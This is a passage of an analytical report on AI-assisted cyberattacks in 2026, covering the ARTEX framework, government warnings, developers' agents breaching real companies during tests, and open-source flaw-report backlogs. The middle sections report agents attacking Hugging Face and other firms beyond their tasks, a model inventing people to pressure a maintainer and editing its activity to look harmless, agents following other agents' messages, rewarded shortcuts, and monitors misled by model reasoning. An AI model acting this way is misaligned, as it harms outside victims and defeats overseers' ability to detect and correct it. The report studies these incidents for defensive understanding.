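The frameworks that turn a model into an attacking agent have spread in the same way. ARTEX is a security-testing harness with no AI model of its own. Its author, a Chinese researcher, put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August, according to myITforum's *ARTEX Explained*. The article also links it to breaches at several South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. On 8 October the author took the code down and said future versions would be private.

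The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 control panels that ARTEX users had left visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after ARTEX was removed. New panels appeared at a rate of fewer than ten a week in August, and between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. Someone posted an English translation on the day the original disappeared, and by 24 November people had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation.

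The other 831 panels appeared before 8 October. Few date from August, so most probably appeared in September and early October, at well over 100 a week. ARTEX was already spreading quickly when its author acted, so the spread cannot be attributed to the removal. The removal may have added publicity or made no difference.

The Hacker News cautions that many of the 8,427 panels belong to researchers and to testers working with permission, and that Intezer counted internet addresses, so a user who moves to a new server counts twice. Half the panels stayed reachable for no more than eight days, so many users may have been counted more than once. Double counting has less effect on the figure of about 4,200 panels online in the final week. In early November TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported an earlier count of more than 1,400, with at least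 a tenth of them used alongside other malicious tools. The counts also miss some attackers, because a careful attacker would not leave a control panel where a security company can find it.

Withdrawing a framework after publication seems to achieve very little. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that copies and a paid edition were still in use in late November, and that one copy contained a backdoor. ZeroFox had seen no ready-made kits for sale in the summer, so a market may have started within a few months. ThreatBook also withdrew the public version of a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that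 copies remain available.

### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November, Britain's NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency named ARTEX as the framework receiving the most attention. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to such frameworks, combined with cheap open models or access that resellers provide illegally. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks knocked services offline and others gave intruders a foothold in the network.

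The NCSC also stressed that none of the weaknesses attackers were using was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no ability they could not already have had. It said attackers were working faster, more persistently and at lower cost, which left organisations that neglect basic security less room for error.

Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, the agency's chief executive had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. This is compatible with the agency's later statement, because AI-assisted attacks could multiply from a low base without raising the total much, especially if some attackers merely switched from older tools to agents. The agency may also not have heard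 until late November about what had begun in September. Determining whether exploitation as a whole is rising requires data on all known attacks, whether or not AI was involved.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Observers think that many of the breaches involved AI, and at least one campaign did, according to an analysis by the security company TrendAI covered in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). But the regulator counts reports of breaches, not attackers, so one break-in at a supplier that holds data for two hundred shops could produce two hundred reports. The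 rise is also rather sudden for a technology that spread over several months, so one or two large campaigns may account for much of it.

Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Three governments therefore saw trouble in the same few months that ARTEX spread. This timing is good reason to think that agents contributed, but it can't show how much, because journalists, victims and officials were all looking for AI by then and would have found more of it even if attackers' use of it had stayed constant.

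### What the cases leave out

If criminals set agents on 1,000 firms and got into 20, and investigators published accounts of five of those break-ins, readers would see five attacks, all successful, even though the success rate was 2%. Of the main cases, only the 2025 espionage campaign has a reported number of targets, and most of those targets seem to have escaped. JADEPUFFER and the Taiwan intrusions show that an agent can do serious damage, but not how often agents fail, so they cannot supply the success rate that was missing from Zero Energy.

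The sample also leans towards careless attackers. Silent Lynx left a server open, the group in Mexico lost its conversations, and JADEPUFFER apparently entered a decoy. Spies who keep their records private and use their own copy of an open-weight model would not appear in these reports. Skilled users of agents may be harder to catch, so the botched ransom note does not show that agents in general are still clumsy.

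It is difficult to tell whether an attack involved AI without the attacker's logs. Investigators otherwise usually rely on style and speed, but chatty comments are easy to remove and quick repetition could come from an ordinary script. They will therefore miss some agents and infer others where there were none. Even with full information, it would be hard to classify an attack by a group that used a chatbot to write its code and did everything else by hand. NCC Group counted 894 victims listed by ransomware gangs in July 2026, the highest monthly total of the year to that point, but the listings do not show whether a person or an agent broke in.

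Most of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell security products or services, including Sysdig, Dream, Intezer, CloudSEK, TrendAI and Trend Micro. Each gains from having found the "first" of something. That is a reason to be sceptical of how they characterise their findings, but a weaker reason to doubt their measurements, particularly where they publish the data. Most of the evidence against Sysdig's headline, for example, comes from its own report. The NCSC and the FBI have no product to sell, but they publish far less detail.

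### How the tempo changed

The best-supported change is that the time between one step of an attack and the next has become shorter. JADEPUFFER diagnosed and fixed a mistake in half a minute. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a criminal whose agents had done this. Some intrusions that used ARTEX reached privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI warning that myITforum cites. These are among the fastest cases, and the reports rarely say how long a good human intruder would have needed. Even so, a SOC that works office hours cannot interrupt an intrusion that begins at midnight and has control by 3 a.m., and a SOC that works all night has to make decisions in minutes that it may be used to making in hours.

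Whole campaigns did not speed up as much. The agents in Taiwan worked for four days, and the group in Mexico spent nine days on six government bodies. That is fast for espionage, but it gives defenders time to notice something, as Taiwan's monitors apparently did. In the cases where investigators could tell who chose the targets, it was still people, and the spies who used Claude had it wait for their approval at important moments. The length of these pauses depends on whether the operator is at the screen, and attackers can remove them once they trust the agent enough.

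Attackers' aims have not changed much either. They still want secrets and money. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of their work more than its goals. They did not need new flaws either. JADEPUFFER got into its first server through a flaw with a 2025 CVE number and exploited one with a 2021 number on the second. Clark expects neglected machines to become more exposed because agents can try every old flaw against them at almost no cost, much as Zhuo and colleagues predicted for small and obscure systems.

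## Reports of AI agents breaking into real systems during tests and routine work

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems without anyone intending it. Most of the agents were taking hacking tests, with safeguards switched off to show what the model could do. Unlike most investigators of criminal attacks, the developers have their agents' logs and can also search runs in which nothing went wrong.

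### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder stole credentials from the company and moved through several of its internal systems. An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts flagged the intrusion, and staff shut the intruder out early the following week. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

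The responders had to sort a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, so it has some reason to tell this story. But the refusals are easy to believe, since a filter based only on the commands would block investigators as well as attackers. The attackers' own safeguards were off, so in this case safeguards delayed only the defenders.

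On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agent used or who was running it, and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI's agents were taking a test that asks a model to find and exploit flaws, and OpenAI (2026) says they targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model did most of the work. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models.

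OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the hacking test but decided not to stop the run. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they shut it down. Cyber testing resumed two days later, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

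According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its internal systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies established that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI therefore found the source partly by luck. Hugging Face might eventually have found it too, because its own investigation had uncovered the name of an OpenAI server.

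IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives a different date, citing sources who told Reuters that OpenAI knew by 16 July. If so, OpenAI waited four days to tell the victim. In a later, more detailed account, OpenAI explains what evidence settled the matter on 20 July, but outsiders cannot confirm what its staff knew on the 16th.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them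 to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings and the slow attribution fall outside that week, so the evidence for them comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent such embarrassing details, though it could have left others out.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks in the test, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers in ways it had not intended. The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. OpenAI says that during training in May, an agent that could not reach the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet attacked an internal service in a failed attempt to get online. In a test after the incident, OpenAI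 found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. However, ChatGPT's users also run far more tasks than OpenAI's testers do.

The intrusion is in some ways stronger evidence of what agents can do than AISI's Zero Energy results. Hugging Face had security staff and AI monitoring, which the range lacked, and the agents still got deep into its systems in a weekend. They also found previously unknown flaws. But a criminal would struggle to repeat this without the unreleased model and enough computing power for hundreds of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could buy, failed every run on Zero Energy. Its part in the Hugging Face attack may have depended heavily on the stronger model and the shared messages.

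### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In August the company found a fourth, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

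According to Anthropic's first account, Claude Opus 4.7 caused the worst damage. The fictional target in its exercise shared a name with a real company, which the model attacked in four runs. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the library's security system removed it after about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The fourth incident was in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after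 failing to abandon its task.

In July Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models, which had apparently believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks that the models reasoned in a biased way, discounting signs that the internet was real, and pursued the task recklessly. It also regrets treating what Claude wrote about its beliefs as proof that Claude held them.

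Anthropic based the new explanation partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, with clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because it continued the attack in most reruns.

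In a simulation of one of these situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

These incidents are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case of how well agents attack. Anthropic describes most of the techniques as basic, and the victims weren't chosen for strong defences. A model that scans 9,000 targets and gets into one has probably found a weak one. The six bad runs out of 141,006 also don't give the rate at which a connected model attacks strangers, because the total covers every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did.

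The incidents are better evidence about whether victims detect intrusions. Anthropic tried to notify the first three victims in late July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of the three break-ins was in April. Public reports of criminal attacks probably omit many intrusions like these.

### One testing company and four developers

All four incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, the security firm behind the FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI, Meta and Google had used Irregular too. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four developers in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests, and that it regards the breaches as a single issue.

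In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website that shared a name with a fictional target. The victim may be the same company that Opus 4.7 attacked, but neither developer has named its victim. Meta confirmed the same week that one of its models had breached another company during testing. A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta did not tell NPR (2026) what the model had done, but a source told Mann that it had changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

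Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the breaches at the end of July and decided it did not need to tell the public. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after a newspaper reported them. The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

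In these cases, models from four companies were told to attack a fictional target, were accidentally connected to the internet, and attacked a real one. One firm's mistake led to all four cases, so they should not count as independent failures of containment. They do show that the behaviour is not specific to one developer's training.

### AISI's nineteen events

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber range exercise with seven models in late July. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

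In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because a person was alert. The two Packhorse volunteers, who had dozens of reports waiting, might have been more likely to give in to this kind of pressure.

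AISI's explanation resembles OpenAI's. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. That cannot be the whole cause, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

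Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of the OpenAI model's actions came from that one run. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions belong to a single line of activity, so the figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

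### How long it took to find out

The developers and testers took anything from a few days to several months to discover what their agents had done.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 19 events | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
| Google's three breaches | May | End of July | 2–3 months |
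| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

AISI responded fastest because its security team was monitoring the network. An alert about unusual data leaving a test machine led staff to the agent within minutes, and they had stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from a general alarm rather than one designed to monitor the test. Anthropic found its incidents only by going back through old transcripts. Each of those runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person or program monitoring it live to step in.

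Most of the organizations told those affected fairly quickly once they knew about the incidents. OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day, and Anthropic contacted its first three victims within three days. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI that its model was involved. The time to public disclosure varied more. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after linking it to its agents, and Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them, but Google did not confirm its breaches for about seven weeks.

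Better monitoring should shorten these delays, but agents can undermine it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Axios reports that the agents that attacked internal systems at OpenAI in July could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The tool still raised the alarm on 19 July, but monitoring would be safer if agents could not access its credentials and if it did not depend on their own accounts of what they were doing.

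## Open-source projects: flaws reported against flaws fixed

AI agents find many flaws without breaking into any system. When a flaw is in open-source software, users' safety depends on how quickly maintainers can fix it. Anthropic publishes a running count of the open-source flaws its models have found and how many have been reported and fixed. This count is the best public evidence available, but readers have used it to calculate fix rates ranging from 0.6% to 12%.

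### What a maintainer does with a report

curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written a good deal about how the project handles reports. According to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, one of the seven people on the security team usually replies within an hour. The team then studies the claim, runs any demonstration that came with it and questions the reporter, which takes between a few hours and several days. It dismisses most reports and moves ordinary bugs to a public list. If the flaw is a real vulnerability, the team and the reporter agree on how severe it is and work out a first patch.

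The curl team spends most of its effort judging reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each one takes hours to days, and good reports take longer than bad ones. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. An agent that writes patches would therefore save curl less time than it would save the two Packhorse volunteers, who needed two weeks to write their fix.

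The hardest question is often whether a bug is a vulnerability. AI models try strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens. This may reveal a mistake in the code, but an attacker gains nothing from it if no real application would use that combination.

### Anthropic's count

Anthropic's dashboard (2026) tracks each finding through several stages. A candidate is anything a model flags as a possible flaw. Six outside security firms check some candidates, and Anthropic reports the confirmed ones to maintainers. It also sends some findings without that check, in some cases because maintainers have asked for them. A finding counts as patched once the project has fixed it.

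Anthropic replaces the figures at each update, but *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a public mailing list, includes a copy of the first set.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

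The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing queue even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The patching rate also seems to have stayed flat, at roughly 100 a month both before and after early September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches, although the number of projects more than doubled over the whole period.

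In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some fixes had probably gone unnoticed, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have since passed for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 61% of the flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

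Some of the reports without a fix may not need one. Of those 1,596 reports, 1,129 had gone to maintainers unchecked, and by November the unchecked total was 3,225 of 5,087. Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may include false positives. Maintainers may also decide that a real bug is not worth fixing. The 12% figure therefore probably understates the share of flaws worth fixing that have been fixed, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

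Maintainers can also fix a flaw without publishing an advisory or replying to the report. Anthropic uses Claude to search for these silent fixes and includes the ones it finds in its count of 629. For half of the reported flaws to have been fixed, Anthropic would have to have missed about 1,900 fixes, three times as many as it has found. That seems unlikely for projects whose code is public.

Users may still be at risk after a flaw is patched. According to its glossary, Anthropic counts a fix once it has "landed", which can happen before the project releases it. The dashboard also does not show how many organisations have installed the fix.

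### Three per cent, or less than one

The security company VulnCheck reached much lower figures. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixed flaws with 37,966 findings, 7,349 of which it describes as "made public".

| Fixed | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1,596 reported to maintainers by May | 6% |
| 629 | 5,087 reported to maintainers by November | 12% |
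| 217 | 7,349 entries in the public ledger | 3% |
| 217 | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 629 | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |

The last two rows show what share of the models' candidate flaws has led to a fix, but they are a poor measure of maintainers' work because maintainers have never seen most of the candidates. About 28,000 had neither gone to a maintainer nor been through a firm's review. Another 4,100 or so had passed review but had not been reported. Some of these 4,100 are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Far more candidates are therefore waiting at Anthropic than with maintainers.

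The 3% is harder to interpret. The ledger lists fingerprints, which are strings of characters that let outsiders check later whether Anthropic has altered its account of a flaw. It includes flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported, along with duplicates and withdrawn entries. Publishing a fingerprint does not reveal the flaw, so "made public" is misleading.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a reply from a German website about AI, points out that 217 is also the wrong count of fixes. That is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the dashboard lists 629 patches. The most likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic keeps a flaw's details hidden for a while after the patch so that users have time to install it. VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low, since it found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic. A CVE record does not prove that a flaw was patched,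 and one flaw can have two records, but most of the 442 probably correspond to flaws that maintainers have fixed.

The same confusion affects VulnCheck's most striking claim, that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes in two months. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over roughly the same period, which is still small beside 12,000 but about fourteen times VulnCheck's figure.

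Infrequent updates to the ledger make short-term trends unreliable. VulnCheck noted in June that it had not changed in nearly three weeks. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger received its first update only around the start of September. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November analysis, warned that the dates when entries were revealed could therefore be misleading.

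### Duplicates, withdrawn findings and severity

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic marks a flaw that others already knew about as withdrawn. VulnCheck's tables show duplicates rising from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and withdrawn findings from 245 to 419. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them, but that reading doesn't fit Anthropic's definition.

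The duplicates are still a problem for maintainers. Anthropic admits that it had already reported many of them, so some projects presumably had to work out that two reports described the same flaw. Removing duplicates and withdrawn findings also reduced the total of reported flaws, which raised the share patched. Even if all of them had been reported and were added back, the November share would be about 9%, still above the 6% in May.

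There is better evidence that others find the same flaws. By September the ledger listed 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, according to Garrity. That number should grow as findings go unreported for longer, and criminals may find the same flaws too.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2%. The rate covers only the 6,376 findings that the outside firms reviewed, a sixth of all candidates, and Anthropic asked the firms to look at the most serious ones first. A finding counts as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer would never fix it. The rate is therefore good evidence that the models rarely invent bugs, but it does not show that 94% of their findings are worth a maintainer's time.

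The models' judgement of severity is much weaker. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A project that ordered its reports by Claude's ratings would give almost all of them high priority.

VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE records, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But flaws would also go unexploited if somebody found and fixed them before criminals noticed, which was the purpose of the programme. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model that found these flaws.

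### What curl made of 45 reports

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and sends the results to its maintainers without human review. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models were producing findings faster than people could check them. The service leaves that checking to maintainers who volunteer. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

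curl signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one email. VulnCheck wrote four days later that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published by then, with nine still undecided. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdict on all 45.

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
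| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

curl thus rejected 40 of the 45 as vulnerabilities, a higher proportion than VulnCheck reported. Yet 41 of the 45 pointed to something that needed fixing. The one that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but far too eager to call a bug a vulnerability, and adds that curl itself has become stricter about what counts.

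The 94.2% refers to findings that a security firm had checked, so this does not refute it. curl is also one of the most thoroughly examined programs, so there may be few serious flaws left to find. Anthropic's analysis had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. An earlier case is more damaging to Anthropic, because its Mythos model reported five "confirmed" flaws in curl in May and the maintainers agreed with only one.

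Results from other projects look better. Professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly when they included a working exploit.

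### From worthless reports to too many good ones

The first complaint about AI in open source was that it produced worthless flaw reports. Until early 2026, people sent curl long, polite reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened, and maintainers had to take the time to disprove each one. On 1 February, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, which had encouraged people to submit dubious reports in the hope of being paid.

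Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that worthless reports to curl have been "practically gone" since the spring. AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, and they were typically accurate, though much too long.

Accurate reports are harder to deal with because a maintainer cannot discard them. In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four reports a week. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In the same post, Stenberg says that he is working longer hours than ever and that his wife is worried. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described a stretch with about ten new reports a day.

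Security reports have risen even more sharply at smaller projects. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, as saying that it received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. The wait for a CVE number from GitHub also grew from two or three days to three or four weeks.

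In the spring, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to write patches. Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. The others had already been waiting or would be harder to fix, so the true average must be longer.

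### Projects that kept up

curl has kept up so far. It had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 when Stenberg (2026) counted them in a post about programming languages. After one report revealed a significant flaw, the project brought its next release forward by a few weeks and fixed 22 vulnerabilities in it on 14 October, as Stenberg, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, had announced. Of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's November email, the team had dealt with all but 11 within two weeks. That is about 73%, compared with 12% for all the projects on Anthropic's dashboard.

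But curl has an experienced team, and some of its members earn money supporting the software. They also say they are close to their limit. A project with two volunteers could not do the same just by working harder.

KIberblick presents its own small scanning programme as another success. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick attributes this rate to the checking it does before reporting flaws. It sent an average of eight reports per project, almost the same as Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports per project does not explain the difference in fix rates. Better checking might explain it, but KIberblick may also have chosen more responsive projects or reported flaws that were easier to fix.

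Commercial teams fixing their own code have moved faster than open-source volunteers. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the total number of open-source patches on the November dashboard.

### Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is out

When the queue of unfixed flaws grows, more people have to keep more flaws secret for longer. Open-source projects have always found embargoes difficult because they often discuss proposed fixes in public for some days before releasing them.

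Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues that AI agents have made this practice unsafe. He is the programmer Schneier quotes, whose agents found an undisclosed flaw from a rough description. Willison recounts that Madhavapeddy saw attempts to exploit a flaw about ten minutes after a fix went up for discussion. A release would normally have followed within a week or two. If attackers need only minutes, they know about the flaw for almost all of that week or two, while users have no protection.

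The ten-minute figure comes from one website. Automated programs have probed websites for years, so the timing does not prove that an AI agent made these attempts. Madhavapeddy's own search with agents is stronger evidence. Similarly, Stenberg has noticed that when curl announces a batch of fixes, researchers with AI tools immediately search for related mistakes and for gaps in the fixes.

One response to the gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed is to give maintainers less time before publication. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the usual publication deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic also promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers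 of reports.

Many projects would struggle to meet such a deadline. The security company Wiz used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and reported them on 24 August 2026. According to the timeline reproduced in Willison (2026), PHP's team acknowledged the reports four weeks later and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after the report. Anthropic's rules do not bind Wiz, but if they had applied, the details could have become public two weeks before the patches, even with the extension. A short deadline protects users if it makes maintainers work faster, but it exposes users if maintainers are already working as fast as they can.

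curl has mostly given up on secrecy for minor flaws. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and these make up more than 90% of the reports it receives. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes the change as a survival measure. It lets outsiders help to judge reports and check fixes before release. Stenberg accepts that it also gives attackers a slightly longer chance to use each flaw. The trade looks reasonable for flaws that could do little harm, especially if agents would soon have found them anyway, but it would be reckless for the most serious ones.

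Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes other organisations that restrict early access to fixes further. These companies collect flaws found by AI, prepare fixes privately and deliver them to paying subscribers or selected members before the public learns of the flaws. This protects subscribers from attackers who study published patches. A hospital would get the Packhorse fix early if its supplier subscribed. Otherwise, it would learn of the flaw at the same time as the attackers.

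## A natural experiment: what early access to Claude Mythos did for large firms

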